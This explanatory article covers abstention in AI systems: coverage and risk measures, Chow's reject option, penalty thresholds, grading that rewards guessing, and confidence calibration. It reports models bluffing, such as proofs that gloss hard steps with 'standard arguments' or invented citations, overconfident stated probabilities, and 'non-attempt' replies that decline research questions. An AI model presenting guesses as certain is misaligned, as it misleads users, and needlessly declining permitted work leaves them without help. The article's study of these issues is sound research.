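# Abstention in AI systems: answering "no solution found" instead of guessing, and what it costs

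## What it means for an AI system to abstain

An AI system abstains when it declines a problem that it would probably get wrong, either with an explicit message or by returning nothing. Abstention makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, because a smaller share of them are wrong. But no system can perfectly identify which of its answers are wrong, so it also declines some problems that it would have solved.

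Research mathematics shows why abstaining can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Suppose a mathematician gives an open question to two AI systems. One returns a ten-page proof with a gap on page seven, which takes real work to dismiss. The other returns "No solution found", which takes a second to read and leaves the mathematician no worse off. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems and recruited thirty expert mathematicians to grade thirty-nine solutions, with two or three experts on each. The errors were in the steps that took longest to check. The referees kept finding solutions that treated the routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest ones, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the result. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*,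 Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report that Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, produced both kinds of output on an earlier set of ten questions from the same project. It returned nothing on four problems and a critically flawed proof on another.

### Four outcomes and four measures

When a system drafts an answer to every problem and then either releases or withholds it, there are four possible outcomes: a right answer released, a wrong answer released, a right answer withheld, and a wrong answer withheld. An ideal system would release every right answer and withhold every wrong one. Older work on classifiers, such as *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015), calls a withheld wrong answer a "true reject" and a withheld right answer a "false reject", which can more plainly be called a lost answer.

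Checking systems sometimes reject correct answers, which is easy to overlook because the user never sees the draft. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an AI agent that checked a valid proof of a First Proof question three times and never validated it. The agent often stalled on conventions that human mathematicians leave unstated.

Four measures summarize the outcomes. Coverage is the share of all problems that the system answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, and conditional accuracy is the share that are right, so the two add up to one. Overall accuracy is the share of all problems, including those the system declined, that it answers correctly. It equals coverage times conditional accuracy.

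Suppose a system faces 100 problems, can solve 50 of them, and answers all 100. Its developers then add a filter that withholds 40 of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 5 of the right ones.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong answers given | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 0 | 40 |
| Right answers withheld | 0 | 5 |
| Coverage | 100% | 55% |
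| Risk | 50% | 18.2% (10 of 55) |
| Conditional accuracy | 50% | 81.8% (45 of 55) |
| Overall accuracy | 50% | 45% |

Conditional accuracy rises by almost 32 percentage points, while overall accuracy falls by 5. A filter of this kind can never raise overall accuracy, because it only removes answers. At best, it removes no correct answers and overall accuracy stays the same. The filter saves time for a user who checks every answer, because they read about one wrong answer for every four or five right ones, rather than equal numbers of each.

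A filter that withheld 45 answers at random would also look like an improvement on some measures. On average it would remove 22.5 right and 22.5 wrong answers, cutting wrong answers from 50% to 27.5% of all problems, but the remaining answers would be no more reliable than before. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, use this point to argue that no single score can show how well a system abstains. They imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly and 4.95% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at separating right answers from wrong ones, since the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5%.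 A fair comparison has to consider both coverage and risk, preferably with the two systems at the same coverage.

The pattern in the table also appears in practice. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained several versions of one small model on difficult problems from the mathematics test MATH, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. The version with no penalty almost never declined, and 88.6% of its answers were right. The version with the heaviest penalty reached a conditional accuracy of 95.8% but declined about 34% of the problems, so overall accuracy dropped from about 89% to about 63%. That is a large loss for a gain of seven points in conditional accuracy, unless a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

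Abstention also can't make up for a weaker solver. In the October 2026 round of First Proof, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra submitted ten solutions and got seven right (First Proof, 2026). Siege, an Anthropic add-on for its model Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the same ten problems and got three right, according to the scores in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Siege's conditional accuracy was 60% and its overall accuracy 30%; GPT-6 Astra's were both 70%. Ten problems are too few for a firm ranking, and the two systems run on different models, so the results are weak evidence about which one judges its own work better.

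All of these measures depend on someone being able to sort answers into right and wrong. Human experts have mostly done this for proofs, because a question can have several correct proofs, as Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Proof*. The dividing line is partly a convention. The project's second round used four grades, and a solution passed if referees found it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. The third round used a scale from -1 to 1 and counted 0.5 or better as correct. A stricter line would raise every system's risk even if its answers stayed the same.

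### Behaviors that resemble abstention

A system abstains when it declines to answer because its answer might be wrong. A system that won't explain how to break into a bank account is refusing because the answer could do harm, even though it might be able to answer accurately. A test that counts abstentions and refusals together will misstate how often each occurs.

A request for clarification responds to a problem with the question. One of the First Proof questions was ambiguous, and one version of Aletheia took a technical term in an archaic sense and based its proof on that reading. The useful response would have been to ask which sense the author meant, however hard the mathematics was.

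Some questions have no answer of the kind they ask for. The correct reply to "What is the largest prime number?" is that no such number exists. That reply is an answer rather than an abstention, and a system that gives it when the requested answer does exist has made an error. A disproof is the equivalent in research. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Each answers a question by showing that a proposed statement is false.

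A harder case is what *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) calls a "non-attempt", a response that declares the problem open, refuses, or surveys known results without attempting a solution. In a sample of 500 research questions, 22% of one model's responses were non-attempts. A prompt that required the model to engage with the problem and list any unresolved steps reduced that to zero, and the share of responses with fabricated citations fell from 38% to 7%. The aim was to collect training material, for which even a flawed attempt can be useful, so declining had little value. A non-attempt lowers coverage just as abstention does, but it carries less information because the model stopped before testing whether it could solve the problem.

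A system can also give partial results instead of answering in full or declining to answer. The prompt in *Discover and Prove* (2026), a system for automated theorem proving, instructs the model not to guess when it can't find a complete solution, and to present only significant partial results that it can prove. By the measures above, this counts as abstention on the original problem, although the user still receives the partial results.

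Finally, a system may return no answer because its software failed. In the second round of First Proof, a technical fault left ProofCouncil without a solution to one problem. ProofCouncil is a harness, which is code that calls one or more models repeatedly to produce a single answer. An answer missing because of a fault reduces coverage but is not evidence about the system's judgment, and the same may be true when a system runs out of time.

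### From the reject option to language models

The idea began with machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow published a paper on optimal character recognition in 1957 and another on the tradeoff between errors and rejections in 1970, both cited in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025). Chow's machine could reject a character instead of naming it, so that a person could handle it. Chow's rule assigns a penalty to rejection and accepts a label only if it is probable enough. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a two-way choice where the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the machine accepts a label only if its probability is above 80%.

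Chow's 1970 paper also showed that rejecting more characters has diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the machine's errors fall as it rejects more, but each further rejection removes less error than the one before. This is because the machine rejects the near-illegible characters first, then starts to reject characters that it would usually have read correctly.

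Chow's result assumes that the relevant probabilities are fully known. In real problems they usually aren't, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes. Nearly every modern system has only confidence scores estimated from data, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) considers Chow's rule inappropriate in that case.

Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied the foundations of the problem in 2010 under the name selective classification. In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable values that developers tune on examples. Zhang and colleagues take their definitions of coverage and risk from the 2017 paper. They also find that work on language models keeps an old division between two kinds of method. In selective answering, the model always answers, and a separate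 score determines whether the user sees the answer. In abstention training, the model learns when to answer and when to decline.

Selective answering leaves the model's drafts unchanged and only determines whether each one is given or withheld. Training can also change the drafts, so a question the model used to get wrong may come out right, or the reverse. A trained model can therefore have lower risk than its predecessor simply because it is better at the task, even if it is no better at declining questions it would get wrong.

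### Language models, reinforcement learning and Lean

A classifier of Chow's kind picks from a short list of labels and can attach a probability to each, whereas a language model produces free text. The model is a neural network that takes a passage and computes a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its numerical values so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probabilities. These probabilities measure how likely the text is, not whether it is true. A false lemma in good mathematical prose can be a very likely continuation, and this is one way hallucinations arise, which are wrong or invented answers presented as if they were known or proved.

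Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A common scoring rule gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Mohamadi and colleagues observe that under this rule a guess never scores worse than declining to answer, so training does not encourage the model to decline. Their own rule gives zero for declining and a negative score for a wrong answer.

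Mathematics has formal proof checkers, which most fields lack. The best known in AI research is Lean. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The proof either compiles or it doesn't, as SiliconANGLE (2026) puts it, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Different models can also share the work. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Google's Gemini DeepThink wrote the initial proof, Anthropic's Claude Code helped turn it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, and the kernel guaranteed that the proof was valid, which neither model could do.

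The kernel can't confirm that the formal theorem is the one the mathematician had in mind, so a person has to compare the two. Of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. But four days later, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs.

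Lean can also serve as a filter, and like other filters, it then produces lost answers. A system that released only certified proofs would have withheld the other 58% of that collection, including every correct proof that nobody had formalized. A certified proof can also be hard to learn from. The first autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem with no earlier solution in the literature was a Lean file. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a later version for human readers, which its author wrote with a good deal of help from ChatGPT and checked by hand.

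## Deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer

A system that can decline needs a rule for when to do so. Suppose a right answer earns a points, a wrong answer loses b points, and declining earns r points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns pa − (1 − p)b on average, while declining earns r for certain. Answering is the better choice when

pa − (1 − p)b > r.

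Adding b to both sides and collecting the terms in p gives p(a + b) > r + b, so the system should answer only when

p > (r + b) / (a + b).

The right-hand side is the threshold. The top of the fraction is how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and the bottom is how much worse a wrong answer is than a right one. As long as a right answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one, the threshold is between 0% and 100%.

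The usual convention sets a = 1 and r = 0, so b is the number of right answers needed to offset one error. The threshold is then b/(1 + b). The table shows how this threshold applies to an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Average score for answering at 80% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | Answer |
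| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | Decline |
| 99 | 99% | −19.0 | Decline |

The threshold depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between the three scores, so multiplying every score by ten or adding five to each doesn't change it. A grader can therefore either punish errors or reward declining. A test that gives 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for declining and 0 for an error has the same 75% threshold as one that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −3 for an error. The 80% threshold in the earlier example of Chow's rule follows from a = 0, b = 1 and r = −0.2. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training scheme by Wu and colleagues in which the user picks a risk level t. A right answer earns 1, an error loses 1 and declining earns 2t − 1, so the threshold is (2t − 1 + 1)/2, which equals t.

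The threshold is a minimum for each answer, so it differs from the system's conditional accuracy. A system with a 75% threshold might release three answers with probabilities of 76%, 90% and 98% of being right, and such answers would be right 88% of the time on average. A user who sets the threshold at 75% because they want three-quarters of the answers to be right will lose answers unnecessarily.

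The filter in the earlier example cut right answers from 50 to 45 and wrong ones from 50 to 10. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses b points, the unfiltered system scores 50 − 50b and the filtered one scores 45 − 10b. The filtered system scores higher when b exceeds one-eighth, so even a user who finds wrong answers only mildly annoying should prefer it.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

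Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Both b and r are then zero, so the threshold is also zero, and even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) made this central to its explanation of why hallucinations persist. A revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI when they wrote the original.

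They first argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can learn that a date belongs in the sentence but not which date. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

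The proof compares generating statements with classifying them as valid or invalid. It uses a set of statements in which half come from the error-free training text and half are random plausible errors. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem is that the model generates errors at a rate at least twice its rate of classification mistakes, minus two correction terms.

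The factor of two arises because errors make up only half the pile, so each error that the model rates above the cutoff adds at least twice as much to its rate of generated errors as to its rate of sorting mistakes. When a true statement falls below the cutoff, the model has failed to learn that fact. The probability it should have given that statement must go to other statements, and nearly all the others below the cutoff are false.

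One correction is the ratio of valid statements to errors, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The other measures calibration, as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their share of real text. Pretraining pushes this gap toward zero, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

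Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), had already proved a result of this kind for arbitrary facts. The later work extends it to models that receive questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning is based on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training text.

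This part of the argument fits research mathematics only loosely, because whether a lemma follows from its assumptions is not an arbitrary fact like a birthday, and a capable model can work it out. Invented citations also fit the argument less well than they seem to, since published works tend to appear in many places and few of them should be one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent citations because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

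The definition of a fact also matters. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework defines truth only by the training source, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it states something that Wikipedia lacks. A correct new theorem would count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper avoids this by starting from any division of statements into valid ones and errors, although it still assumes that all the training text is valid.

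Hallucination is not inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, notes that models can abstain. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be very bad at predicting text. Developers could in principle use later training to teach a model to decline where it lacks knowledge, and several methods do reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think the problem persists because developers choose data, methods and models by their scores on tests that reward guessing.

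On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. The company's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini has the higher overall accuracy, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a twelfth of the credit for a right one. Few people who look up facts would set the penalty lower than that.

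Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", including the mathematics tests MATH and Omni-MATH, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a hallucination can score higher than "I don't know". Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and they acknowledge that larger test collections include some questions where declining is correct. Those questions seldom count toward the scores that developers advertise.

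Grading is probably only part of the explanation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Many developers train a reward model to predict such ratings and then train the language model to score well on it, so the language model learns to favor confident answers too, and changing the benchmarks would not remove that pressure.

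In *Why language models hallucinate*, a commentary on OpenAI's summary, Abbott rejects the diagnosis more broadly. Abbott argues that OpenAI confuses generating fluent language with generating valid statements, and that its claim to have found the source of hallucinations rests on this confusion. Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucinations to pretraining, and use grading to explain why later training hasn't removed them. Abbott's objection would be strong if OpenAI blamed grading for the existence of hallucinations, but the claim about grading concerns incentives, and the arithmetic behind it holds whatever one thinks about fluency and validity. It is still unclear how much of the remaining hallucination these incentives explain.

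### Stating the threshold in the question

Exams have long penalized wrong answers. India's JEE entrance exam uses or has used such penalties, and the American SAT did in earlier years. Students know the penalty before they start, so they can decide when a guess is worthwhile. A language model usually can't, because test designers who penalize errors mostly introduce the penalty when scoring, after the model has answered.

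Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in each question. For example, the model might be told to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a confidence target t, the penalty for a mistake is t/(1 − t). (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for 75% as 2; its own formula gives 3, which the 2026 version uses.) The researchers also want these instructions added to the major benchmarks. A separate hallucination test would do less, because a model that declines to answer would still lose points on the other benchmarks.

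Stating the penalty in the question also makes the grading fair, even if the number is arbitrary or random. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does in real use, but that harm varies by question, application and user, and developers would never agree on one number. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model scores best under some values and a bold one under others. If it is stated, one model could be the best at every value, because it can adjust its behavior to each.

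The 2026 version calls a question that states how answers are scored an "open rubric" question, and tests whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it declines. The test was run in February 2026 on four leading models of the time. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

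| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Stated penalty of 0 | Stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With ordinary grading, the safeguard lowers every model's score, so a developer who cares about the leaderboard would leave it out. With stated scoring, it raises every score. The small gains in the middle column come from having a second try, because when the stated penalty is zero, the procedure never declines and instead picks the better of the two answers. The right-hand column is therefore better evidence that declining raises scores when penalties are stated.

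Telling a model how its answers will be scored can also draw out correct answers that it would otherwise withhold. Without the safeguard, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.37 to 0.46 once the question said that errors carried no penalty. GPT-5-mini scored lower than o4-mini under ordinary grading, but when both were told to make their best guess, it scored 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%.

The four models in the SimpleQA experiment declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but Mohamadi and colleagues found that eleven frontier models hardly reacted to penalties between 1 and 100. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four SimpleQA models had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) note that on *AA-Omniscience*, a knowledge test with a penalty of 1, a model that declined everything would have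 ranked fourth out of 36.

Wei Xing, an assistant professor, criticizes this remedy in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but thinks they would spoil the product for its users. Xing argues that people want a confident answer to any question and that deciding whether to answer takes much more computation than guessing, so the business incentives of consumer AI favor guessing. The experiment above supports the point about computation, since its safeguard needs two answers and a comparison, while a guess needs only one answer.

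Xing's objection is strongest for casual chat, where answers are cheap to produce and errors often go unnoticed. It is much weaker for a mathematician who might spend a day on a flawed proof. Tripling the computing bill is worthwhile if it saves the mathematician that day of work.

### Choosing the penalty

To set a threshold, a system's operator needs to know at least roughly how much better or worse each outcome is than the others. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's specification for its models only ranks the outcomes, with a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Every threshold between 0% and 100% is consistent with that ranking.

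Mohamadi and colleagues use the penalty for a wrong answer to represent both the harm an error does and the time needed to check an answer, which ranges from milliseconds for trivia to hours for a formal proof. They suggest, as examples, a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, equivalent to confidence thresholds of 50% and about 99%. These values are plausible but not measured, and a practitioner can do better by estimating the harm and the checking time separately.

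Suppose a right answer is worth v to the user, checking an answer costs c, and an error that gets past the check does harm h. If the check misses a fraction m of errors, a right answer earns v − c, and a wrong one loses c + mh on average. With declining set at zero, the threshold becomes

(c + mh) / (v + mh).

This assumes that the user checks every answer and never rejects a right one. If checking takes more effort than a right answer is worth, no threshold makes the system worth using.

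The invented figures below show how the calculation works for a student who wants ideas for approaching a problem and for a researcher who wants a lemma to build a paper on.

| | Student brainstorming | Researcher using a lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a right answer (v) | 60 minutes saved | 20 hours saved |
| Cost of checking (c) | 5 minutes | 6 hours |
| Share of errors the check misses (m) | 20% | 20% |
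| Harm of a missed error (h) | 10 minutes | 200 hours |
| Net gain from a right answer | 55 minutes | 14 hours |
| Average loss from a wrong answer | 7 minutes | 46 hours |
| Equivalent penalty | 0.13 | 3.3 |
| Threshold | 11% | 77% |

The student should see almost any idea with a reasonable chance of working. A system tuned for the researcher would withhold most of the suggestions that make brainstorming useful. If it were tuned for the student instead, the researcher would get too many plausible but false lemmas.

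Most of the researcher's penalty comes from errors that survive checking. The six hours of checking add 6 to the average loss, while the one-in-five chance of losing 200 hours adds 40. That 200-hour harm is also the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on how much work will rest on the lemma before someone finds the mistake. But the researcher doesn't need a precise estimate to know to ignore answers that are more likely wrong than right. The threshold would be 53% if the harm were 50 hours and 94% if it were 1,000 hours.

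The researcher could also use the lemma without checking it. A right answer would then save 20 hours and a wrong one would lose 200, so the researcher would need to be at least 91% confident for using it to be better than having no answer. Comparing this policy with checking shows that, on these figures, the researcher should decline lemmas below 77% confidence, check those between 77% and about 96%, and use the rest unchecked. If the harm were 1,000 hours, checking would be worthwhile up to about 99%. Very few confidence estimates are reliable enough at that level to justify skipping the check.

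Better checking lowers the threshold. Suppose the lemma comes with a proof that Lean has accepted, so the researcher only has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. If that takes an hour and misses 1% of errors, the threshold falls to 14%, close to the student's. Much less certain answers are then worth the researcher's time, because errors are easy to catch. Checking can also become more of a burden, as it does when the same few experts have many answers to check.

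The value of declining, r, isn't always zero. If a colleague could supply the lemma and save the researcher a net 5 hours, then r = 5 and the threshold rises from 77% to 85%. If the researcher would miss a deadline without an answer, r is negative and the threshold falls.

A simpler method is for the user to decide how many right answers would make up for one wrong one. Someone who says three has chosen a penalty of 3 and a threshold of 75%. This method doesn't account for differences among errors, which can be large. For example, Kalai and colleagues note that a mistake about an elevator's capacity limit matters far more than a made-up expansion of an acronym, and that overestimating the limit is especially dangerous.

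### One penalty for many users

Because the student and the researcher need such different thresholds, no fixed penalty can suit everyone who uses a general-purpose system. Mohamadi and colleagues demonstrated this by training small models on logic puzzles, each model with a different penalty for errors. The model trained with no penalty scored 0.837 per puzzle when errors lost no points, but −2.36 when each error lost 20. A model trained with a 10-point penalty scored 0.559 under the 20-point penalty.

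In their MATH results, a moderate penalty is best for a wide range of judgments about how bad an error is. Compared with training without a penalty, a penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% of all problems and lowered overall accuracy by only one percentage point. Raising the penalty to 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75% but lowered accuracy by about 25 more points. Of these three models, the one with no penalty is best only if an error is less than about a fifth as bad as a right answer is good, and the one with a penalty of 10 is best only if an error is more than about seven times as bad as a right answer is good. A developer who had to ship a single model would probably choose the one with a penalty of 1. It would serve many users well, but it would give those most concerned about errors more than twice as many wrong answers as the most cautious model would.

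The natural solution is to set the threshold for each request. This is easiest with selective answering, because the operator can change one number without changing the model. If the model itself decides whether to answer, the prompt must include the threshold and the model must have learned to follow it. Pan and colleagues avoid asking the user for a risk level. Instead, they adjust the reward for declining during training, based on how often the model gets each question right. That may teach a model more about its own limits, but a question's difficulty doesn't indicate how much harm a wrong answer would do.

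A practical weakness of per-request confidence thresholds, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rarely state one when they ask a question. The operator therefore still has to choose a default. A sensible default depends on the setting. It might be low in a brainstorming tool and high in a tool that feeds lemmas into a longer proof, with users able to change it. Operators may also want to limit how low users can set the threshold when wrong answers would harm other people. For example, someone who posts unchecked proofs online loses little if they are wrong, but each reader who tries to verify them can lose hours.

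## Estimating whether an answer is right

A 75% threshold is useful only if the system can estimate how likely each answer is to be right. It can estimate this from the probabilities the model computed while writing the answer, the model's stated confidence, a comparison of several attempts, or a separate checker. All these signals sometimes fail, and they can do so in two ways.

### Calibration and ranking

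A signal is calibrated if its scores match how often answers are right, so that about 80% of answers with a score of 80% are right. A signal ranks well if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

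A signal can rank fairly well and still be badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each and then tried to settle them all. The researchers excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly posed. For the other 87, the average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine, or 10.3%. The probabilities still ranked the conjectures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714.

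| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated probability | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

A filter that keeps only the highest-scoring items needs good ranking, and a threshold stated as a probability also needs calibration. The model rated 17 of these conjectures at 75% or more and settled four of them, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 could have used the ratings to pick these, but a user who took the 75% literally would have expected about 13 successes. The model made these forecasts before starting work, which is harder than judging a finished answer. The AUROC is also a rough estimate, because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely linked problems.

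Calibration is easier to fix than ranking. An operator with enough past results can replace each score with the success rate of similar scores, so that a stated 85% becomes roughly 38% in this case. If the new scores stay in the same order, AUROC, which measures ranking, doesn't change, so fixing poor ranking requires a better signal.

Researchers often summarize calibration with one of two numbers. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across bands like those above, weighted by the number of answers in each band. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the conjectures, the model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by stating 50% every time.

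Both numbers also depend on how often the model is right, which makes them unreliable for comparing models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, describe two models that state 100% confidence in every answer. The more accurate one gets the better calibration score, although neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. One remedy they suggest is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. After such adjustments, the model that had looked better calibrated often looked worse.

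### Signals from a single answer

The signal that needs the least extra computation is the probability of the answer's tokens. The model already computes these probabilities, so the operator only has to average their logarithms. But they depend on the wording. "Erlangen" and "She was born in Erlangen" are the same answer to a question about Emmy Noether's birthplace but can have very different probabilities. Training on human ratings can also distort the probabilities. Providers of commercial models often withhold them, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*.

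A second method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability the model assigns to "True" as the estimate. This takes only one short extra call, but it too needs token probabilities. The estimate can also be biased, since a model may rate its own answer above a better-supported alternative.

An operator can ask any model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. The main problem is that these numbers often bunch near the top. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the 90–100% band. On one version of the test, its average confidence in that band was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of those answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same version. An operator who released GPT-5.6 Sol's answers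 only when its stated confidence was at least 95% would release many wrong answers and withhold very few answers overall.

Models vary widely in how well they estimate whether their answers are right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 to answer 200 private multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking one of the four options at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. These scores partly reflect accuracy, but a model that does worse than this random baseline clearly misjudges how likely its answers are to be right.

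### Agreement among repeated samples

A model that is unsure often gives different answers when it tries the same question several times. The simplest way to use this is to take the most common answer and use the share of attempts that agree with it as the confidence score. Ten attempts take about ten times as much compute as one, which matters when each involves a long chain of reasoning.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares two signals, agreement between samples and the model's stated confidence, on 17 sets of questions, using three open models that reason at length before answering. When there were several samples, stated confidence was averaged over those that gave the most common answer. The table gives the AUROC of each signal and of a plain average of the two.

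| Signal | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining the model's stated confidence with agreement between its answers worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. Asking for a stated confidence and running each question twice is therefore a good starting point for an operator on a budget.

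The ranking of these signals can change with the model and the task. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B, an older model without extended reasoning, on questions about tables. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52 and P(True) had 0.57, both close to chance, while methods based on repeated samples reached 0.74 to 0.75 with five samples per question. An operator should measure the signals on the model and kind of question the system will handle.

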